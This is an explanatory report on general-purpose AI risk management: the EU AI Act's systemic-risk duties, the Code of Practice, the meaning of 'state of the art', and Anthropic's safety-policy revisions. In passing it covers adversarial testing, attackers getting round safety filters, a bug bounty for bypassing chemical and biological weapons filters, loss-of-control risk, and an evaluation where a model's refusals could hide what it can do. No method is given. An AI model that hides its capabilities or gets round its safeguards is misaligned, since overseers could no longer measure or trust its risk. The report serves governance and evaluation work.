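# General-purpose AI risk management: what the codes require and what companies do

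## The rules on general-purpose AI risk management and whom they bind

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To manage the risks of such a model, its developer finds out what large-scale harm it could cause, decides whether the risk is low enough to proceed, and keeps it low after release. Before 2025, the developers who did this followed their own policies. The European Union has since made it a legal duty for developers of the most capable models, and California and New York have passed their own laws.

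The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) is the fullest account of what general-purpose AI risk management should involve. The Code is voluntary, but the statute behind it, the EU's AI Act, is binding. Accounts of who must do what often confuse the two, so this section starts with the Act.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a general-purpose AI model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

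"Significant generality" cannot be measured exactly, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, offers a rule of thumb in its guidelines. A model normally counts if it can generate language, images from text or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures the computation used in training. The threshold is low. The Commission estimates that training a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is also only indicative, because a model above it may be too narrow to count and one below it may still be general enough.

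The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based outside the EU is also a provider if it offers the model there, even if only through a programming interface or a download. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In practice, this limits the duties to the few companies that train models from scratch.

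Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Because the test is relative to the most advanced models, a capability that puts a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, even though a person could still do the same harm with it.

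Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, a model can enter this class in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

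A provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will. In the same notification, it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end once it has informed the provider. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

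A fixed compute threshold is an awkward way to identify the most advanced models, because the frontier keeps moving. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted this in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of such models at about 33 in July 2025 and calls this a notable discrepancy with the drafters' intention. The figures conflict less directly than that suggests, because one counts companies and the other counts models, and a single company can easily have several models above the threshold. The expected growth in the number of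 models is a better reason for concern. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the figure in the consolidated text is still 10^25.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

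Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, sale or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
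- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came to market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and the fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Soder and Prović.

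### The Code and its ten safety commitments

Article 55 states the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in one sentence, which a company could interpret in almost any way. European law usually supplies the missing detail through harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standardisation bodies. Soder and Prović point out that developing these standards can take years, but the duties were to start in August 2025. The Code serves as a stopgap, since the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.

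The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, which began in July 2024. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Code, the process had more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. The experts worked through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They finished more than two months after the original deadline, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

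Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act MEP negotiators* describes a letter from seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. They objected that the third draft of the Code made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". The final text partly addresses their objection. Every signatory must consider fundamental rights and society as a whole in a structured process for identifying systemic risks. But the Code names only four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people.

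The finished Code has three chapters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, corresponds to Article 55, and applies only to models with systemic risk. Each commitment has numbered measures that set out what it involves.

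| Commitment | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Write, apply and update a state-of-the-art policy for managing systemic risk, and give the AI Office access to it |
| 2. Risk identification | Find the systemic risks of each model through a structured process and develop scenarios for them |
| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, trace the paths to harm, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release |
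| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Apply safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards, and keep the report up to date |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign risk duties across the organisation, provide resources for them and promote a healthy risk culture |
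| 9. Serious incidents | Track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce risk |

The fourth commitment is the one that can stop a release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to define their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax the criteria when a launch date is close. CSET judged the chapter as a whole to be far more demanding than practice at the time.

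### Who signed, and what a signature proves

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code as of 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

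Meta has not signed the general-purpose AI code either. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, later confirmed that Meta had signed another code under the AI Act, but that code is about labelling AI-generated images and other media and does not cover managing systemic risk.

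The number of signatories is also a poor indication of how many companies have to meet the ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the whole Code, and many signatories are small or specialised firms. The chapter applies only when a signatory has a model with systemic risk or chooses to treat another model the same way.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only those that comply with a European harmonised standard are presumed to conform. CSET nevertheless describes the benefit of signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act, and UGGC Avocats describes it in similar terms. The CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*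 (2025) records the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. A signatory that follows the Code therefore has a strong case that it complies, but no guarantee, since according to the Commission's own guidelines only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The European Commission (2025) states that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign it. Meta, which declined to sign, must still meet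 every obligation in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, and the natural way to show compliance is to compare its measures with the Code's commitments.

A signature is also weaker evidence than it looks because it records a promise about future conduct, which the company can withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the text at least every two years, and signatories are invited to sign any updated version but may decline. For the first year, the Commission also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, so a company listed as a signatory in early 2026, for example, might still have had much to implement.

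### The other instruments

The Code builds on earlier company policies and commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies on severe risks in 2023, and these already tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers jointly made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Soder and Prović's summary, the companies agreed to set up a risk-management framework, test models before deployment, invest in safety research, and cease development if they could not guarantee safety. The last promise is very strong on its face, but the commitments came with no detailed guidance and no oversight, and a company that broke them risked only embarrassment. The safety framework in the Code's first commitment comes directly from these earlier efforts, but the Code specifies what it must contain, and a supervisor receives the unredacted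 text.

The American state laws are closer in content to the Seoul promises, but they are legally binding, like the AI Act. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable, and puts its heaviest duties on those with large revenues. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. The AI Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a sufficiently capable model has the same duties as a large one, although the Code lets it report in less detail. New York's RAISE Act has much the same design as SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 is a related measure.

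California requires companies to publish their frameworks. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office their full framework and Model Reports, but they must publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET considers this one of the chapter's main weaknesses because it leaves outsiders little to examine. A public framework lets anyone compare what a company says with what it does, but the company has reason to keep it general because competitors and critics will read it.

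The older American instrument is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary guidance for all kinds of AI and divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), usually called the Berkeley profile, adapts the framework to general-purpose models. It is meant mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Its minimum expectations include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, using adversarial teams to test for dangerous capabilities, and revisiting all the priority steps at each major decision to continue or stop.

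The Berkeley profile is more open than most such texts about the limits of measurement, and recommends that developers keep track of important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". The Code requires measurable risk tiers for each of its four mandatory risks. One of these is loss of control, and it is far from clear that anyone can yet measure it well. The profile also covers more subjects than the Code requires signatories to address, with guidance on correlated bias and labour market disruption, which a signatory might consider and then set aside.

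| Instrument | Who is bound | What a developer must write | What it must report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Code as one way to comply | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model | Models with systemic risk, serious incidents and, under the Code, Model Reports, all to the Commission or its AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, for breach of the Act |
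| Seoul commitments | Companies that chose to join | A risk-management framework | Nothing on a fixed schedule | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on large companies | A published safety framework | Serious safety incidents, to the state | Civil penalties |
| NIST framework and Berkeley profile | Nobody; both are guidance | Records of risk tolerances and of choices among safeguards, as recommended practice | Risk factors, through system cards and similar documents, as recommended practice | None |

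Two other instruments are peripheral to this comparison. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a guidance document that lists AI risks and recommends countermeasures for them. Under the G7 reporting framework, which the OECD administers, companies can choose to describe publicly how they apply the voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

Soder and Prović describe an "almost remarkable consensus" among the instruments on principles. They find that the texts differ in how prescriptive they are and in what happens to a company that ignores them. The AI Act and its Code are among the most demanding on both counts. CSET argues that their influence could extend beyond Europe, because a model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train is so expensive that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for countries with looser rules. This argument is stronger for work on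 the model itself, such as evaluations before release, than for safeguards that a company can switch on and off by region.

### The risk-management cycle and three gaps

Under nearly all these instruments a developer goes through the same cycle: identify, analyse, decide, mitigate, govern, report. For cyberattacks, the developer identifies the risk by describing how an attacker might use the model, say to find flaws in power grid software. It analyses the risk by testing how well the model finds such flaws and estimating how likely and severe an attack would be. It then decides whether the result falls within the limits it set beforehand. If it does not, the developer mitigates the risk, perhaps by blocking certain requests or restricting access to vetted users, and under the Code it must then restart the assessment with the safeguards in place. Governing means giving named people responsibility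 for each step, with the authority and resources to carry it out, and reporting means telling somebody outside the team what happened. Signatories of the Code must complete the full cycle before they place a model on the market, and repeat it when something undermines their earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. Between full cycles they run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, for example after a given amount of further training.

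A company can fall short at several points between a written standard and a safe model, and the evidence and remedy differ for each. The company's policy may not meet the Code's requirements. For example, the Code requires a safety margin, which is an allowance for error between the measured risk and the limit, so a policy without one falls short. Anyone who can obtain both documents can find this gap by comparing them.

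The gap between a company's policy and its conduct is harder to see. A company may promise to finish its tests before release and then release the model while some are still running, or it may run them with too little time or computing power to learn much. To find out, outsiders depend on what the company discloses, on employees who speak up, or on an authority that can demand records. The Code requires signatories to assess whether they have followed their own framework at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and to record any failures to follow it, with the reasons.

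Even a company that keeps every promise may have an unsafe model. Testers may fail to draw out a dangerous capability, or attackers may find a way round a filter that passed all its tests. The Code requires companies to account for both possibilities when they set a safety margin, but no written rule can guarantee that the margin is wide enough. Conversely, a company with a thin policy may have a safe model because the model is not very capable or because the company was lucky. How strongly compliance indicates safety depends on how well the required tests and safeguards work.

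## What "state of the art" means and who decides it

The Code requires developers to do much of their risk management work to the "state of the art", a standard that rises as research advances. A fixed list of required tests would have been useful only briefly, because a test that is hard for one year's models may be trivial for the next year's. Article 55 of the AI Act uses the same phrase for model evaluations, so companies that have not signed the Code must also meet that standard when they evaluate their models.

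According to interface, a European technology policy think tank, regulators of fast-moving technology struggle to write rules that are specific enough to show companies how to comply but won't be out of date before they take effect. Requiring the state of the art keeps the rules current, but companies still have to work out what it covers. Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to tell whether a particular test qualifies as state of the art, or who decides when experts disagree.

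### The definition and where it applies

The glossary of the Safety and Security chapter, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether that is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

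Under these definitions, best practice isn't necessarily good. Suppose every leading developer tested for bioweapons risk with multiple-choice questions and considered this the best method. Multiple-choice questions would then be best practice, even if academics had shown that another method predicts the risk far better. The academics' method could be state of the art even though no company used it.

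The chapter demands the state of the art in these places:

| Provision | What must be state of the art |
|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The safety framework, when the developer writes it and after each update |
| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations |
| Measure 3.3 | Methods of risk modelling, which traces the paths from a model to a harm |
| Measure 3.4 | Methods for estimating how probable and how severe the harm is |
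| Appendix 2.2 | The light benchmarks that show a model to be no riskier than an accepted reference model |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of whether the safeguards work |

Almost everything in the table concerns how a developer measures risk. The Code requires safeguards only to be "appropriate" and cybersecurity only to be "adequate", which gives a company more room to argue about its safeguards than about its tests. The Code's opening recitals narrow this difference by adding that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

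A signatory that relies on a particular method must also record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request. It must update its report on a model if better evaluation methods appear and materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. In principle, those methods could come from research outside the company, such as a university paper.

### Why company practice cannot settle the question

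The fullest attempt to say who decides is *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. It starts from the wording of the Code, under which a method becomes best practice when providers accept it. The state of the art has to go beyond best practice, so acceptance by providers cannot make a method state of the art. Eder and colleagues conclude that a wider group of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, has to validate such a method.

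Companies still belong to that group. The Future Society (2026), in a summary under the same title, explains that anyone can advance the forefront if their claim is robust. Peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation (collecting experts' judgements in a structured way) could show that a claim is robust.

The case for outside validation rests more on what a regulator can enforce than on what "state of the art" means. The Code's definition does not mention checking, and a method can be better than anything companies currently accept before any outsider has checked it. But if a company's word were enough, any company could declare its own tests state of the art, and the AI Office would have no basis for disagreeing.

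### Three criteria and the law behind them

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a candidate measure. It must be available, meaning providers could feasibly adopt it. It must be proportionate, which The Future Society describes as sitting "at the optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden", with more demanding measures justified where risks are uncertain or elevated. And it must be verifiable, so that people outside the company can examine the documentation and reproduce any test results the claim rests on.

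They ground these criteria in EU legal precedent, and EU law has other standards that change with technology. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, for example, regulators base pollution limits for large industrial plants on the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if the industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions. The Commission decides which techniques qualify after exchanging information with governments, industry and environmental groups, and plants then have about four years to comply. Under the EU's data protection law, companies must similarly weigh the state of the art against the cost of implementation when they secure personal data.

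The AI Act's harmonised standards are also meant to change as methods do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, the Act calls for "generally acknowledged" state-of-the-art methods, and the legislator expects the standards' authors to specify these methods and keep the standards up to date. "Generally acknowledged" suggests methods that most specialists already accept, which is a lower bar than the Code's "forefront".

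These precedents suggest that a public body can maintain a moving standard and take cost into account. They are less helpful on speed, because a four-year delay is tolerable for a factory that may run for decades, but a developer may replace its leading model within months.

### From a research result to a requirement

Eder and colleagues also propose a process for keeping the standard up to date. It begins with monitoring to find risks for which current measures are inadequate or missing. Anyone, including researchers and companies, can then develop measures for these risks and send the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office assesses the evidence against the criteria, with help from its Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art.

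Some of the monitoring already happens outside government. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) maps unsolved problems, identifies who is best placed to work on each, and comes with an online repository that its authors intend to keep current. Monitoring may be harder inside the AI Office. In the July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan developments at the frontier. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

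To put the process into operation, Eder and colleagues make five recommendations to the AI Office:

- issue guidance on how to assess a claim, including how to judge whether a measure is effective;
- set up secure channels through which people can submit and share evidence;
- give the Scientific Panel a formal role in advising on contested or important claims;
- collect regular input from existing networks of researchers, evaluators and government AI safety institutes;
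- maintain a register of the measures that currently count as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The register would affect developers most. Without it, each company has to work out for itself what counts as state of the art, and may learn only after releasing a model that the AI Office disagrees. The AI Office can tell signatories what it expects through the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs, but a register would also inform researchers, evaluators and companies that have not signed.

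Companies could easily do what is on a list of this kind and nothing more. The Code's standard is generally "at least" the state of the art, which offers some protection. Under the Code, an alternative that is more efficient and has equal or better safety results also deserves recognition as an advance. The list would need to allow for such alternatives, or it would discourage the innovation that the moving standard is supposed to reward.

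### A worked example: an uplift study

An uplift study measures how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Suppose a university team recruits 200 people with no laboratory training and gives half of them a model with its safeguards removed and the other half only a search engine. Everyone plans a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and the group with the model does much better. A second university repeats the trial with new participants and finds a similar difference. The two teams then ask the AI Office to recognise such trials as the state of the art for evaluating biological risk. The Code already lists human uplift studies as one method, alongside much cheaper ones such as sets of questions, but it does not say when a developer needs one.

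Two universities have run the trial, so it is possible, but a developer preparing a release has less time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and recruiting and testing 200 people could take much longer. The AI Office would have to decide whether "available" means possible at all or possible within a normal release schedule. It would also have to consider whether a smaller developer could run the trial or pay someone else to run it.

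Proportionality is harder to apply. Suppose the trial costs €1 million, a question set costs €50,000, and the trial is the better guide to real danger. Both methods are then on the frontier in the economist's sense, because neither is both cheaper and more effective than the other. The criterion would exclude a method that cost €2 million and revealed less than the trial, but it doesn't settle the choice between the trial and the question set. The AI Office must also judge how much the extra accuracy is worth.

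One sensible answer is to make the more demanding test depend on the result of the lighter one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the Code already does this between full assessments, when worrying results from lighter tests lead to more extensive ones. It also links the Code's references to proportionality and precaution to a Commission communication from 2000 on the precautionary principle. In the example, a developer could skip the trial if its model scored low enough on the question set to show little dangerous knowledge, but not if the model came close to a danger level, though someone would still have to choose the score that triggers the trial.

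The second university's result helps verify the first, but it shows only that the finding is stable under similar conditions. It doesn't show whether volunteers planning a harmless procedure tell us much about a determined attacker with several months to work. The Code treats this as a separate requirement, called external validity. Two trials can also agree because they share a flaw. If both had been too small to detect a modest effect, both would probably have found nothing, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. The AI Office could reasonably accept the trial as the state of the art for measuring help to novices and reject it as evidence about trained biologists.

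### Cost and secrecy

A standard that changes as research advances is difficult to budget for. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage estimated that a large company with reasonable safety work already in place would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the systemic-risk provisions. His main exception was elicitation. For the highest risk tiers, the draft set engineering time for elicitation at 75 per cent of the time spent on a company's largest non-safety project. Brundage thought this would force companies to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut other work.

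The final Code has no such figure. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation and an "adequate" engineering budget, which is more flexible but sets no upper limit on what a company may have to spend. If a competitor spends ten times as much on elicitation and finds dangerous abilities that everyone else missed, the state of the art may well have advanced.

Brundage also proposed updating the Code every quarter and letting companies follow the previous version for one more quarter so that they could plan. The lead drafters suggested reviews at a steadier pace, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Eder and colleagues address cost by counting the burden on companies as part of proportionality, and their register would at least show when expectations had changed. But none of their five recommendations sets a transition period. If the register changed while a developer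 was halfway through a two-month evaluation, the developer would need to know which standard applied. The Code's rule that a company should update its report on a model within "a reasonable amount of time" does not settle this.

Outsiders can verify a method only if they can see how it works, but a detailed account of how to extract dangerous knowledge from a model would also help an attacker. Eder and colleagues would allow partial disclosure where full publication would raise security concerns or make the method less effective. The secure channels and restricted parts of the register serve the same purpose. This arrangement depends on the AI Office's ability to keep secrets. Brundage wrote that the EU had yet to demonstrate that ability, and feared that companies' forecasts of future capabilities would end up in an insecure repository that showed hackers whom to target. He also said he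 was unusually unsure how much information companies should withhold.

Even with secure channels for sharing, a developer has reason to keep a better test to itself, because disclosing it helps competitors and raises the standard that the developer must meet. A large developer may instead want to share an expensive test, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford it if it became the standard. The AI Office would therefore have to consider who was proposing a measure and who would bear most of the cost.

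### Weak practice and disagreement between experts

A regulator that wants feasible measures will naturally look at what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures it examined. Widespread use shows that a measure is feasible, but not that it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as limited. A standard based on current practice could therefore lock in methods that nobody has shown to be effective.

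Eder and colleagues guard against this by letting anyone propose a measure and by treating missing or inadequate practice as a gap to fill. A method that no company uses can still qualify if companies could feasibly adopt it. This helps only if a better method exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists problems that remained open more than a year after the Code first required state-of-the-art risk modelling. When the whole field is weak, even the best available risk model may be poor, and a company that uses it will still have met the requirement. The Code relies on the safety margin to cover that possibility. A register could make the margin easier to set if each entry described the method's known weaknesses as well as its status.

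Under the memo's proposal, the AI Office would decide when experts disagree, with an opinion from the Scientific Panel if the claim is contested. But the Office would have little basis for deciding if both sides have published reproducible results. Expert elicitation would only measure the disagreement. The Court of Justice would still have final authority over what the Act means.

The pool of experts is also small. Three of the memo's seventeen authors contributed to the workshop paper on risk modelling, a fourth co-wrote the Berkeley profile, and a fifth co-wrote *From Code to Compliance*. This isn't improper in a young field, but peer review gives less assurance when reviewers and authors often work together.

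Some disagreements are about values rather than expertise. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refused a task in a capability test, it might have been unable to do the task, or able but unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger, while counting them as failures would risk missing it. Deciding which error is worse requires a value judgment, and a more experienced panel would not necessarily make a better one.

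Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points at which developers make such choices, and require developers to disclose and explain what they chose. This would complement a register of methods, because two companies can apply the same approved test and score it differently. The proposal would not establish which choice the AI Office should accept, and Martino Lena does not want the Office to prescribe one.

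### The position in late 2026

It is unclear whether the AI Office has adopted any of the memo's recommendations. The European Commission has published some guidance on how the safety chapter applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In it, the Commission directs developers to the relevant provisions, including the one on matching tests to a model's expected tools, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Writing in November 2026, three months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Martino Lena found that providers' own criteria still partly determined what counted as compliance and as safety. Without a settled list, a developer has to judge for itself what the state of the art is, record its reasons and be ready to defend them to the AI Office.

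## The written safety framework and the people responsible for it

A developer's safety framework is its written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and it contains much of the developer's reasoning about risk. Commitment 1 of the Code covers what the framework must contain and when it must be in place, and Commitment 8 covers the people responsible for carrying it out.

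### What a framework must contain

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, a framework needs only a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. But it must also cover:

- the trigger points at which the company runs lighter tests between full assessments, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the company's criteria for acceptable risk, including its risk tiers, and the reasons for them;
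- the safeguards that each tier calls for, in outline;
- estimates of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed with a model, and how;
- who is responsible for each part of the work;
- how the company updates the framework and who has to approve an update.

A company can define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools it gives the model, among other things. Each kind of trigger misses some changes. Tests every three months could miss a sudden jump in capability during a training run, while tests tied to training compute could miss the effect of connecting a finished model to the internet, which takes almost no training. A company that relies on a single kind of trigger will therefore find it hard to give the justification the Code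 requires.

The item on outside influence is easier to satisfy than it looks. A company that gives governments no say can simply write that down.

### When it must exist and who sees it

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. If a company notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans a release on 5 April, it has three weeks to confirm its framework, because the deadline of two weeks before release (22 March) comes before the four-week deadline (29 March). These deadlines matter most for a company's first model with systemic risk, since later models will usually come under a framework that already exists.

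"Confirmed" means that the framework has received the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. The Code does not specify whether the board, the chief executive or a committee must approve it. The company chooses and explains its choice in the framework.

The AI Office then gets access to the unredacted text within five business days. If a company confirms its framework at the last moment, the Office could have about a week to read it before the release. Commitment 1 doesn't require the company to wait for the Office's approval, so the Office's influence comes from its power to ask questions and, if necessary, enforce the Act.

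A company must assess its framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that it will not be able to follow it. Reasons can include a planned change in how it develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, or a serious incident. A near miss at another company can also count if it involved a similar model. In each assessment, the company must consider whether its processes will suit the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. If it finds a risk that it will break its own rules, it must write a plan to fix the problem.

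Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Readers can learn a lot from a changelog, as Anthropic's record shows.

### Anthropic's policy and its revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. It also committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

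The revision log that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, together with the policy's own changelog, gives this history:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations, from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the threshold for automated AI research split in two |
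| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the scope of a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance |
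| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed in July 2026, making five versions in five months. That is a lot for a document meant to constrain its author, though several of the changes added checks or removed ambiguity.

Even small edits to a safety framework can matter. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework changed one footnote, so the security standard for its third safety level no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, but few people outside the company would have noticed the change without a changelog.

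Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops the unilateral pledge to pause and separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both side by side for each capability threshold. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

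Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such flaws. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

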